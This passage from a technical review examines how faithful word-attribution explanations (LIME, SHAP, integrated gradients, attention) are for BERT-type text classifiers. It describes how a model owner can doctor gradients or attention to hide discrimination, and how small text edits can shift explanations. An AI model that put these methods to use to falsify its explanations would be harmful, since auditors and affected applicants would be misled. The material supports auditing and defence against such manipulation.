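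| Classifier and study | Dataset | LIME | Anchors | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Attention | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with recurrent layer (DeYoung and colleagues) | Film reviews | 18.7 / 9.3 | – | – | 14.2 / 11.2 | 12.9 / 9.7 | 5.8 / 33.0 |
| Same | FEVER | 21.2 / 1.4 | – | – | 5.9 / 13.6 | 3.7 / 12.2 | 3.4 / 12.2 |
| Same | MultiRC | 21.3 / −7.9 | – | – | 7.7 / 6.4 | 3.6 / 5.2 | 2.9 / 8.1 |
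| Same | CoS-E | 22.3 / 14.3 | – | – | 12.4 / 22.6 | 8.0 / 21.7 | 7.2 / 22.4 |
| Same | e-SNLI | 43.7 / 38.9 | – | – | 18.0 / 47.2 | 10.5 / 58.3 | 8.1 / 48.7 |
| BERT (Hase and colleagues) | SNLI | 82.2 / 20.0 | 55.7 / 11.9 | 34.0 / 43.8 | – | – | – |
| Same | FEVER | 33.9 / −0.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 | 17.8 / 9.7 | – | – | – |
| Same | MultiRC | 39.8 / −5.2 | 24.5 / 5.4 | 15.5 / 13.2 | – | – | – |
| BERT with counterfactual training (Hase and colleagues) | SNLI | 75.3 / 27.1 | 48.9 / 31.0 | 43.2 / 32.9 | – | – | – |
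| Same | FEVER | 22.1 / 0.4 | 11.9 / 6.4 | 13.7 / 5.0 | – | – | – |
| Same | MultiRC | 28.6 / −5.9 | 14.6 / 3.3 | 11.8 / 4.7 | – | – | – |

LIME does better than gradients and attention on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in every row. The other methods rank less consistently. On four of the five datasets that DeYoung and colleagues used with BERT, gradients do better than attention on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. On SNLI, Anchors does better than LIME on sufficiency, which it was more or less designed for, but clearly worse on comprehensiveness. After counterfactual training, Anchors does worse than LIME on both, so its earlier advantage depended on how BERT happened to treat unfamiliar fragments.

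Attention looks particularly weak. Its sufficiency is the same as that of random scores on FEVER and worse than random on e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues also found that, on film reviews, attention agreed best with human annotators, but LIME's explanations were more faithful by both deletion measures.

The gap between LIME and integrated gradients gives a rough idea of how much faithfulness a user may lose by giving up deletion. Averaged over the five datasets in the main results of Hase and colleagues, comprehensiveness was 51 points for LIME and 22 for integrated gradients. Counterfactual training, which makes fragments familiar to the model, shrank the gap from 29 points to 19. Much of that reduction is a change of scale, because the best scores that local search found also fell. With counterfactual training, LIME went from 87% to 88% of the local-search average and integrated gradients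 from 38% to 46%, so the training removed only a small part of the difference between them.

But the loss varies among methods that avoid deletion. Edin and colleagues tested DecompX, which explains a transformer by tracking each token's contribution through all its layers and components. On long Yelp reviews it was the best of the eight methods, ahead of LIME and KernelSHAP, even though the test altered the text as those two methods do. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* also found that DecompX and ALTI, another method built for transformers, scored best among the methods it compared. These results are strong evidence that leaving the text alone need not make an explanation less faithful.

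These results don't show that DecompX is the best method in general. On SNLI, LIME and integrated gradients seemed to do better in the same study. DecompX's normalised comprehensiveness on Yelp ranged from 0.75 for one classifier trained on film reviews to 0.44 for another, so the same method can be fairly faithful to one model and much less faithful to another. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second classifier combines words in ways that attribution methods don't account for, but did not test this. All their classifiers had between 66 and 124 million parameters, far fewer than current large language models.

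### Trained explainers and agreement with LIME

Trained explainers had the weakest results. In early experiments, Hase and colleagues found one to be far worse than the other attribution methods and left it out of their comparison. They give no scores, so their finding is weak evidence about later designs. PFLex came closer to LIME in its own deletion test, but the words it picked were still less influential than LIME's.

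Developers of trained explainers often also report agreement with LIME, but this does not measure faithfulness. An explainer that copied LIME perfectly on "not good film" would have 100% agreement and would still give "film" a score that the classifier's behaviour does not justify. An explainer that produced the exact Shapley values would disagree with LIME about the order of "good" and "film", but would rank them correctly for comprehensiveness.

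High agreement says less than one might expect even when LIME is reasonably good. Suppose an explainer's scores have a correlation of $a$ with LIME's, and LIME's have a correlation of $b$ with the true contributions. The explainer's correlation with the true contributions can then lie anywhere in the range

$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} .$$

With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.6$, this range is 0.19 to 0.89. The explainer could therefore be much more or much less faithful than LIME, and we can only find out which by testing it against the classifier itself.

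### Planting a shortcut

One way to avoid both circularity and fragments is to build a classifier whose most important words are known in advance. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this by planting shortcuts, simple rules that let a model find the label without understanding the text. They used three kinds of rule:

- *Single token*: a special token, absent from the original data, determines the label.
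- *Token in context*: the special token determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- *Ordered pair*: two special tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The last two imitate real shortcuts. Earlier studies had found that BERT classifiers of film reviews largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", where no single token gives the answer. The test runs as follows:

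1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the special tokens at random positions and set the labels by the rule. Add the copies to the training data, which grows by 20%.
2. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. If the first is right almost every time and the second half the time, only the shortcut can explain the difference.
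4. Compute word scores for the first classifier and check whether the special tokens come out on top.

The third step worked well. The classifiers trained on the shortcuts labeled at least 99.7% of the test texts correctly, while the others labeled 50% correctly. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of special tokens among the top $k$ words, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut. They also measured rank, which is how far down the ranking a user must read to find all the special tokens. If a method puts the two tokens of an ordered pair first and fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

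One study tested gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME on BERT and an older recurrent network. Some of the most popular versions did poorly even with simple shortcuts, while a method that other researchers had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The results also depended on small settings, including the baseline and whether the scores were calculated from the logit or the probability. With plain gradients and two categories, choosing between the logit and the probability can't change the ranking, because it multiplies every word's score by the same factor. With integrated gradients, that factor varies along the path from the baseline to the input, so the ranking can change.

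These results undercut any general claim that perturbation-free methods are less faithful, but planted shortcuts are an easy case. One or two tokens determine the label, whereas an ordinary review may contain a dozen words that support different labels. A method could find every planted token and still mishandle "good" after "not". An auditor can use the test to choose software, but not to check individual explanations of the finished screening model, because that model has no planted answer to compare them with.

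### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether users can infer from a feature's score what would happen if that feature changed. Their main result concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

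Together, the two properties fix the scores for any model of the form $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$:

$$\phi_j=f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_j(X_j)\bigr],$$

where the average runs over the baseline. The score compares the output at the feature's actual value with the output at the baseline values, and what the model does just above or below the actual value need not affect it.

Suppose a screening model uses an applicant's years of experience, with zero years as the baseline. In one version, each year adds 0.05 to the applicant's score. In another, each of the first six years adds 0.1 and each later year subtracts 0.025. Both versions give an applicant with ten years 0.5 points for experience, so SHAP and integrated gradients report the same value. But an eleventh year would raise the score in the first version and lower it in the second.

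The theorem generalises this example. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to one feature near its current value, such as rising and falling, and any rule that tries to tell them apart from the scores alone. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each of the two. Then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. This holds under two conditions:

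- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

The theorem applies equally to SHAP, which perturbs the input, and integrated gradients, which deletes no words. Neither can guarantee an answer to the user's question, because both require scores to add up to a total measured against a distant baseline. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, whose scores need not add up, or the plain gradient, which correctly answers questions about sufficiently small changes. It is therefore narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable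 requirements at once.

The theorem covers integrated gradients for questions about changes to word vectors, because those vectors are continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for features with many separate values, which would include a position in a text that could hold any of thousands of words. When SHAP treats a word as either present or absent, the feature has only two values and the theorem doesn't apply directly. The scores can still mislead, as the Shapley value of "good" does for anyone who wants to know what deleting the word would do.

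The theorem is also only about guarantees, so it leaves open whether SHAP usually gives the right answer for models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of these experiments used text, so how often the problem arises in text classifiers is still unknown.

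Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. To find out whether an output ever changes by more than $\varepsilon$ as a feature moves within a distance $\delta$, they test $n$ random values. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n ,$$

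with no false alarms. For an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05 and $L=1$, five queries give a 92% chance. The number rises exponentially when several features can change together, to roughly 20,000 queries for ten features and a chance of over 90%.

This supports the defenders of perturbation, who also want to answer an applicant's question by changing the application and rerunning the model, but it doesn't support SHAP's way of turning such queries into scores.

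## Whether a dishonest model owner can still falsify the explanation

A classifier's output on one text does not determine the word scores. The classifier in the earlier example gives "not good film" a 0.2 probability of being positive, compared with 0.5 for an empty text. The Shapley values of the three words, −0.4, +0.1 and 0, add up to the difference of −0.3, but so do scores of 0, 0 and −0.3, which attribute everything to "film". The output gives one equation for three unknowns, or for 200 unknowns if the text is an application with 200 different words. LIME and SHAP get the missing equations by running the classifier on altered copies of the text. A perturbation-free method has to get the missing information from another source, and whoever controls that source can influence the scores.

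Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, reach a similar conclusion about people who receive one decision and one explanation from a remote service. They compare the service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives a different reason. Many innocent rules would have led to the same decision about any one person, so the service can present one of those rules instead of its own. A rejected applicant can check that the explanation fits their own case, but not that the service treats anyone else the same way. False explanations eventually contradict each other across cases, but finding a contradiction takes many queries, and Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that the chance of success is low in practice.

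### Where the missing information comes from

Perturbation-free methods can get information about the model from these sources:

- The model's internals, such as gradients, attention weights and intermediate vectors. The owner built the model and controls all of them.
- Labels that someone made earlier with LIME or SHAP, as for PLEX. These labels record the model's answers to altered texts, so the owner can falsify them too.
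- The model's outputs on other real texts. An auditor can choose these texts, and the owner cannot give false answers to ordinary applications without changing real decisions.

Real texts are the hardest of these to falsify. FastSHAP can use them through its stand-in model, though that model may attribute a prediction to words that merely tend to occur with the real cause. But the owner must not choose the texts. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), which studies the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is, cites earlier work on manipulating explanations that consist of examples.

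Real data can also help check an explanation that someone else produced. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) does this with nearest-neighbour models, which compare each case with similar real cases and never need the classifier's output on an unnatural input. The paper tests this check on classifiers doctored to mislead LIME and SHAP. The check would probably be harder to apply to long texts, because two applications rarely share many words.

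### Why gradients can change when predictions don't

Almost all the points between BERT's word vectors correspond to no text, so predictions on real texts fix the classifier's output at isolated points but leave its slope at those points free. Two small functions illustrate this. Let $a$ be 1 if an application mentions parental leave and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b$ do the same for experience. Two screening models compute these rejection scores:

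$$F_1=a,\qquad F_2=a+6a(1-a)b .$$

The extra term in $F_2$ is zero whenever $a$ is 0 or 1. Both models therefore reject exactly the applications that mention parental leave. For an application that mentions both subjects, the attribution methods give these scores, with zero as the baseline:

| Method | $F_1$: parental leave | $F_1$: experience | $F_2$: parental leave | $F_2$: experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
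| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

According to gradient times input, parental leave counts in favour of the applicant in the second model. Integrated gradients attributes the rejection entirely to experience, which has no effect on any decision. The Shapley values are correct for both models because they depend only on the outputs for the four possible combinations of words, which are the same in both models. An owner who wanted to falsify the SHAP explanation would have to change some of those outputs.

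Integrated gradients satisfies implementation invariance, the rule that equivalent models must get equal scores, but the rule does not prevent manipulation here. Sundararajan and colleagues define two networks as equivalent only if their outputs are equal for all inputs, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* likewise defines the axiom over the model's whole domain. For a text classifier, that domain includes word vectors that no text produces, and integrated gradients runs the model on such vectors along a line from the baseline to the text. Halfway along the line, where $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, $F_1$ is 0.5 and $F_2$ is 1.25, so the two models are not equivalent and the rule does not require them to get equal scores.

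Agreement along the line is necessary for a guarantee, but it isn't sufficient. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, imagine a bank whose loan model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The bank adds a third input, the tax that the applicant has paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It also adds a term to the score:

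$$1000\,(0.4\times\text{income}-\text{tax}).$$

The new term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But for a woman whose income is 1 in the model's units, gradient times input now gives −0.9 to gender, +400.1 to income and −400 to tax, so the decision appears to depend almost entirely on income and tax. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same three scores, even though both versions of the model agree at every point on the integration path. The outputs along the path determine the sum of the scores, but each input's share also depends on the slope in other directions. Implementation invariance therefore protects integrated gradients only if the models agree both on the path and near it.

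Anders and colleagues also prove that if real data vary in only $d$ of the $D$ directions in which the input could vary, then for any classifier and any chosen target, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all real data and has gradients close to the target. When the gradients and the target are scaled to at most 0.5 in size, their mean squared difference is at most $d/D$, which is 0.01 if the data vary in 10 of 1,000 directions. The theorem also covers gradient times input and the basic form of relevance propagation. When the researchers altered image classifiers in this way, accuracy changed by only about 0.2 percent. A single altered model produced misleading explanations from gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

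They left text to future work, but the argument is, if anything, stronger for text. A sentence cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, because replacing a word swaps its vector for a different one. This makes $d$ zero, so in theory an owner could choose every gradient freely. A real network could only approximate a function with those gradients, and the theorem does not show how much accuracy the owner would lose.

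It also makes their proposed defence difficult to use on text. The defence keeps only the part of a gradient that lies in directions in which real data vary, and text may have no such directions. It keeps this part because two models with the same outputs must agree on it. This made explanations of the altered image classifiers much more robust, although estimating the directions for one set of photographs took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

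### Why attention can change when predictions don't

An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, and different weights can produce the same average. If three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, putting all the weight on the middle token gives 1, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) extends this to BERT, whose value vectors have 64 numbers. For a text with $N$ tokens, the weights can change in at least $N-65$ independent directions without affecting the head's output, even though they must stay positive and add up to 1. A 200-token application has at least 135 such directions.

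A model may not be able to produce all of these alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the analysis ignores how the model computes the weights from queries and keys, and finds that the size of the key vectors also matters. For texts of up to 64 tokens, a head's output and value vectors determine its weights.

Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. The remainder can include negative numbers, so *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version that is a valid set of attention weights. Both methods apply to fixed value vectors, but an owner can change those too. A weight of 0.01 on a value of 90 contributes as much as a weight of 0.9 on a value of 1. An owner could therefore give "parental leave" very little attention without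 reducing its influence, in an application of any length.

### What researchers have tested

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, showed that an owner can make a text classifier's gradients highlight irrelevant words while nearly all its predictions stay the same. The manipulation affected integrated gradients least, but still affected them. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that attention weights can mislead in the same way with little loss of accuracy, and that people who saw such explanations believed a gender-biased model ignored gender.

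Both studies used BERT and older recurrent networks, which are much smaller than current language models. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine whether an owner can manipulate the explanations of a newer text classifier. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates explanations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, without changing its predictions. This shows that the problem extends to another kind of model, but not whether it affects newer text classifiers. The mathematical arguments do not depend on a model's size, so larger classifiers are probably vulnerable too, but it is unknown how easily their explanations could be manipulated or how much accuracy the classifiers would lose.

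| Method | What it reads | Who controls that | Manipulation by the owner | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, SmoothGrad | Slopes at or near the text's word vectors | Owner | Shown | Film reviews, sentence pairs, question answering and biographies (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues) |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes between the baseline and the text | Owner, and whoever picks the baseline | Partly shown on text, clearly shown on images | The same texts; images (Anders and colleagues) |
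| Relevance propagation (LRP) | Weights and activations | Owner | Shown on images, none found on text | Images (Anders and colleagues) |
| AttnLRP | Weights, activations and the order of operations | Owner | None found | – |
| Attention weights | Attention weights | Owner | Shown | Biographies, film reviews and reference letters (Pruthi and colleagues) |
| PLEX and PFLex | Word vectors, and labels from LIME or SHAP | Owner | None found for the explainers; shown for LIME and SHAP | Tables of personal attributes (LIME and SHAP) |
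| FastSHAP with a stand-in | Outputs on real inputs | Whoever chooses the inputs; the owner controls the outputs | None found | – |
| Rationale models | Words chosen by the selector | Owner | None found | – |
| B-cos classifiers | Weights and activations | Owner | None found | – |

Methods marked "none found" in the table may be untested. AttnLRP is a modified form of gradient times input, and rearranging a network's multiplications can change the scores AttnLRP gives, so there is little reason to trust it more than ordinary gradients. Rationale models restrict the owner more, but the owner can still train the selector to pass on its own decision through harmless words.

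### Comparing unlike methods

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods that differ as much as possible. LIME and SHAP don't use gradients, so misleading gradients don't affect them. If a gradient method gave the highest scores to "experience" and LIME gave them to "parental leave", an auditor would have good reason to investigate. Comparing gradients with integrated gradients would be a weaker check, since one altered image classifier produced misleading explanations with both.

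It is still unclear whether one text classifier could mislead every method at once. LIME and gradients each have a known weakness, but Wang, Tuyls and colleagues did not establish whether an owner could exploit both weaknesses in the same model. They cite a 2020 paper by Dimanov and colleagues about models that conceal unfairness from multiple explanation methods, but that work involved simpler classification tasks.

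Comparing methods also produces false alarms. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that applied six attribution methods to four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, so disagreement at that level is normal for unmanipulated models. An auditor could train a few ordinary classifiers on similar applications and measure how much the methods disagree on them, but would need suitable data and a good idea of how the owner built the real model.

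The auditor could also retrain the suspect model, which may remove the manipulation. But retraining changes the model, so if the explanation then changed, the auditor couldn't tell whether the original explanation had been misleading or the retrained model worked differently.

### Letting the auditor choose the texts and compute the explanation

An auditor with enough access can run the explanation software, which stops the owner from picking a convenient method, baseline or random seed. But the owner can still doctor the model so that its gradients are misleading even when computed correctly.

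An auditor who chooses the texts can check the decisions directly. Le Merrer and Trédan describe how associations test a bouncer by sending several people who differ only in the feature that may be causing the discrimination. For the screening model, an auditor could write pairs of realistic applications that differ only in whether they mention parental leave, and submit them through the ordinary application form. If the model reverses its decision on a share $p$ of such pairs, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent pairs will reveal this is

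$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

With $p=0.1$, 30 pairs give a chance of about 96%. This method also perturbs the input, but it uses complete texts that real applicants could have sent, and the owner has to treat them like any others. The owner might still notice two nearly identical applications, so the auditor would probably have to submit them at different times and vary the wording.

Paired texts only test features that the auditor already suspects. LIME proved useful by revealing that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody would have thought to test with a pair of posts. An auditor could use word scores to find candidates and paired texts to test them, but the owner could doctor the model so that the real cause is not among the candidates.

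There is also no general procedure that always catches a dishonest owner. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes proofs that fairwashing remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on explanations produced after training instead of inspecting the model directly. It also reports that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known algorithm can solve every case quickly. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that several detection strategies exist but none can eliminate fairwashing completely.

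### Proving which model produced the explanation

Everything an auditor learns about a model is useless if the owner uses a different one to make decisions. The owner could also make decisions with one model and explain another. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with cryptography. Their system relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. In the example of a bank and a loan applicant, it works as follows:

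1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to its model. This is a short string that reveals nothing about the weights but ties the bank to them, because it cannot later pass off other weights as the committed ones.
2. The bank also commits to a random number. Each applicant sends another, and the sum of the two determines LIME's random samples, so the bank can't keep trying seeds until it likes the result.
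3. The bank returns its decision, the LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed model, with the agreed settings.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof without access to the weights.

A proof covers an individual applicant's own case. Consistency checks instead require comparing many decisions and explanations, which one person rarely has.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three datasets about income and credit, with 300 samples per explanation. With standard LIME, producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. To save time, the proof only verifies that the reported scores are close enough to the best possible fit, instead of repeating LIME's regression. A LIME variant that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof.

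The neural networks in these tests had two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights, while standard BERT has about 110 million. Researchers are actively working on proofs for language models, and *VRMaaS* (2026) cites zkGPT, a 2025 framework for proving what a language model has computed. But a proof of a LIME explanation must also cover the model's output on every altered copy of the text, which means 5,000 runs at the default settings. Gradient times input needs only one forward and one backward pass, so dropping perturbation could make explanations of large classifiers much easier to prove, although *ExpProof* covers only LIME and its variants.

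A valid proof would confirm that the bank had computed LIME's explanation correctly, but not that the explanation is faithful to the model. With its default settings, LIME gives "film" a score of about +0.1 in "not good film", although the word never changes the probability and its Shapley value is 0. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent manipulation when the model itself is corrupt. A bank could commit to a doctored model, explain it exactly as agreed and produce a valid proof for every applicant.

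They suggest a proof of training for this case. *ZKBoost* (2026) describes such proofs and provides one for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The owner commits to a dataset and then proves, without revealing the data or the model, that an agreed training procedure produced the model from that dataset. If the agreed procedure trains only for accuracy, the owner can't secretly add a second objective that shapes the explanations.

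The owner still supplies the dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which also certifies models relative to training data the provider has committed to, excludes cases where the provider can choose or forge that data. A firm could add invented applications to its training data to steer the model's behaviour and still prove that it had followed the agreed procedure. To rule this out, an independent party would have to check the data before the firm commits to it.

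## Whether small edits to the text can still change the explanation

Even when the model's owner is honest, whoever writes the text can influence the explanation. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, describe a classifier that names a disease from a patient's account of a skin rash and joint pain. They replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The classifier still named the same disease, but the word "joint" fell from third place to eleventh in LIME's explanation. A doctor who reads only the top few words would no longer see that symptom.

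Editing the text to change its explanation is input-side manipulation. Safeguards against a dishonest owner, such as cryptographic proofs, do little to stop it because the software correctly explains the edited text.

### Measuring stability

An explanation method is stable if similar texts with the same prediction get similar explanations. To test this, researchers look for the edit that changes an explanation most while meeting conditions such as these:

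- The classifier still predicts the same category.
- Only a limited share of the words may change.
- Each replacement is the same part of speech as the original word and close to it in meaning, according to word vectors adjusted to keep synonyms together and opposites apart.
- The whole text keeps roughly the same meaning, which researchers estimate by having another network turn both versions into vectors and comparing them.

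Burger and his co-authors also require the top-ranked words to stay in the explanation. Without this rule, an editor could replace the most important word, and its disappearance from the ranking would be weak evidence that the explanation is unstable.

Edits that meet these conditions can still change the text's meaning. In an example from Burger and Walter's *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025), a permitted edit moved a patient's rash from the "knees" to the "hips".

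The researchers then need a number for how similar two explanations are. Spearman's correlation treats a swap of the two lowest words like a swap of the two highest, and it can't directly compare rankings that contain different words. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, which Webber and colleagues introduced in 2010, avoids both problems. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, give it as

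$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d}.$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the first $d$ words of the two rankings, $|A_d\cap B_d|$ is the number of words they share, and $k$ is the length of the rankings. The user chooses $p$ between 0 and 1, and a smaller $p$ gives more weight to the top words.

Suppose the top five words for a film review are "tedious", "film", "plot", "slow" and "acting". Someone changes "film" to "movie", and the new ranking is "plot", "tedious", "slow", "movie", "acting". With $p=0.5$, the calculation is:

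| Depth $d$ | Words in both top-$d$ lists | Share in common | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | tedious | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | tedious, plot | 2/3 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| 4 | tedious, plot, slow | 3/4 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| 5 | tedious, plot, slow, acting | 4/5 | 0.031 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.28. The weights add up to only 0.97, so two identical five-word rankings would score 0.97. In general, the maximum for rankings of $k$ words is $1-p^k$, which is further below 1 when $p$ is large. With $p=0.9$, the two rankings score 0.21 and the maximum is 0.41. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.29 for $p=0.5$ and 0.50 for $p=0.9$, so the same pair of explanations looks much more similar when the lower ranks count for more.

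### LIME with and without edits

Burger and colleagues tested LIME on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They used film reviews, symptom descriptions, and texts labelled for gender bias, which averaged 230, 29, and 11 tokens respectively.

They first left the texts unedited and changed only the number of altered copies that LIME used, from 1,000 to 7,000. The average similarity to the explanation from the default 5,000 copies was 84% for symptom descriptions, 82% for the gender-bias texts and only 72% for film reviews. LIME's rankings therefore vary considerably even when the text is unedited, and any test of edits has to account for this.

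The main experiment allowed a tenth of the words to be replaced, and always at least three, although an appendix gives the limit as a fifth. The table shows the share of top-ranked words that stayed at the top, averaged over the three models. Random edits use synonyms picked at random, and chosen edits are those that changed the explanation most.

| Texts | Top words counted | No edit | Random edits | Chosen edits |
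|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Symptom descriptions | 3 | 83% | 81% | 71% |
| Gender-bias texts | 2 | 90% | 75% | 73% |

Burger and colleagues emphasise that chosen edits moved the top words more than twice as many places in the ranking as LIME's own variation did. But the effect on what a reader sees is smaller, since about 4.1 of the top five words in a film review stay in the top five without an edit and about 3.7 do with one. On the shortest texts, random synonyms changed the explanation almost as much as chosen ones, probably because three words are more than a quarter of an eleven-word text.

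Some of the remaining difference may be noise. The search computes a new LIME explanation for every candidate edit and keeps the edit whose explanation differs most from the original, so it also favours edits whose explanations differ by chance. The edits made the texts less natural too. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled for film reviews and more than tripled for symptom descriptions.

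They also tried the method on 300 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hate speech. In one tweet that already contained "thinking", they changed "think" to "thinking". "Thinking" rose from fifth place to first, and "liberals" fell from first to second. This is partly because LIME gives a single score to all occurrences of a word, and the edit made two different words identical. A moderator would still have seen "liberals" near the top, but a word with no obvious connection to hate speech now ranked above it.

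### How the similarity measure affects the verdict

Burger, Walter and colleagues varied the similarity measure while keeping LIME and the general attack the same. They used DistilBERT and 50 texts for each combination of dataset, measure and threshold. An attack succeeded if it pushed the similarity between the old and new explanations below the threshold. The table gives the success rates for a threshold of 50%, before and after a correction for synonyms.

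| Measure | Gender-bias texts | With synonym credit | Symptom descriptions | With synonym credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBO, $p=0.5$ | 40% | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| RBO, $p=0.7$ | 28% | 14% | 20% | 12% |
| RBO, $p=0.9$ | 7% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Jaccard index | 88% | 0% | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 2% | 92% | 0% |
| Kendall's tau | 100% | 86% | 100% | 96% |

The Jaccard index is the number of words that two lists share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. Depending on the measure, a researcher could report that LIME almost always fails on these texts or that it rarely does.

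The synonym correction addresses a flaw in these measures, which otherwise count "movie" as an entirely new word when it replaces "film". In the five-word example, the Jaccard index is 4/6, or 0.67, without the correction. If "film" and "movie" count as 90% the same, it rises to 4.9/6, or 0.82. RBO with $p=0.5$ rises only from 0.28 to 0.30, because "movie" is in fourth place and the lower ranks have little weight.

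The collapse of the Jaccard and footrule results suggests that most of the apparent instability came from the replacement words. However, the correction may be too large, because Burger, Walter and colleagues estimated how synonymous two words are from ordinary word vectors. These vectors tend to place words used in similar contexts close together, even when the words have opposite meanings.

The conclusion that Kendall's tau is far too sensitive applies to the printed formula, but not necessarily to the usual one. Kendall's tau normally counts the pairs of words that two rankings put in opposite orders, but the printed formula counts the positions at which the rankings have different words. In the five-word example, only "acting" keeps its position, so the printed formula gives a similarity of 0.2. Yet seven of the ten pairs of words are still in the same order if we treat "movie" as "film".

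RBO with $p=0.5$ puts half of its weight on the first place, so two rankings with different top words always score below 0.5. Rankings that share a top word score at least 0.625 if they contain at least two words. No pair can score between these values, and the success rates were identical for thresholds of 50% and 60%. The figures of 40% and 24% are therefore the shares of texts in which the attack displaced LIME's top word. Giving credit for synonyms did not change these figures, so the new top word was apparently not just a synonym of the old one.

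Even these rates depend on how thoroughly researchers search. Burger and Walter tried a broader search on 20 texts from each dataset. On symptom descriptions, it raised the success rate for the same measure and threshold from 22% to 50%. In one description, changing "really sick" to "truly sick" was enough. A failed search therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is stable, although a longer search also has more chances to succeed through LIME's random variation.

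### Gradients and attention under edits

Methods that don't delete words are also sensitive to edits. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested integrated gradients on sentences from film reviews. When they replaced less than 10% of the words, the average Spearman correlation between the old and new word-importance rankings was 0.65 for DistilBERT and 0.64 for RoBERTa. With randomly selected edits it was about 0.80 for both, so the choice of edits clearly mattered. When they replaced 40% to 50% of the words, the correlation fell to 0.31 for DistilBERT and 0.42 for RoBERTa. They counted negative correlations as zero, so the true averages may be lower.

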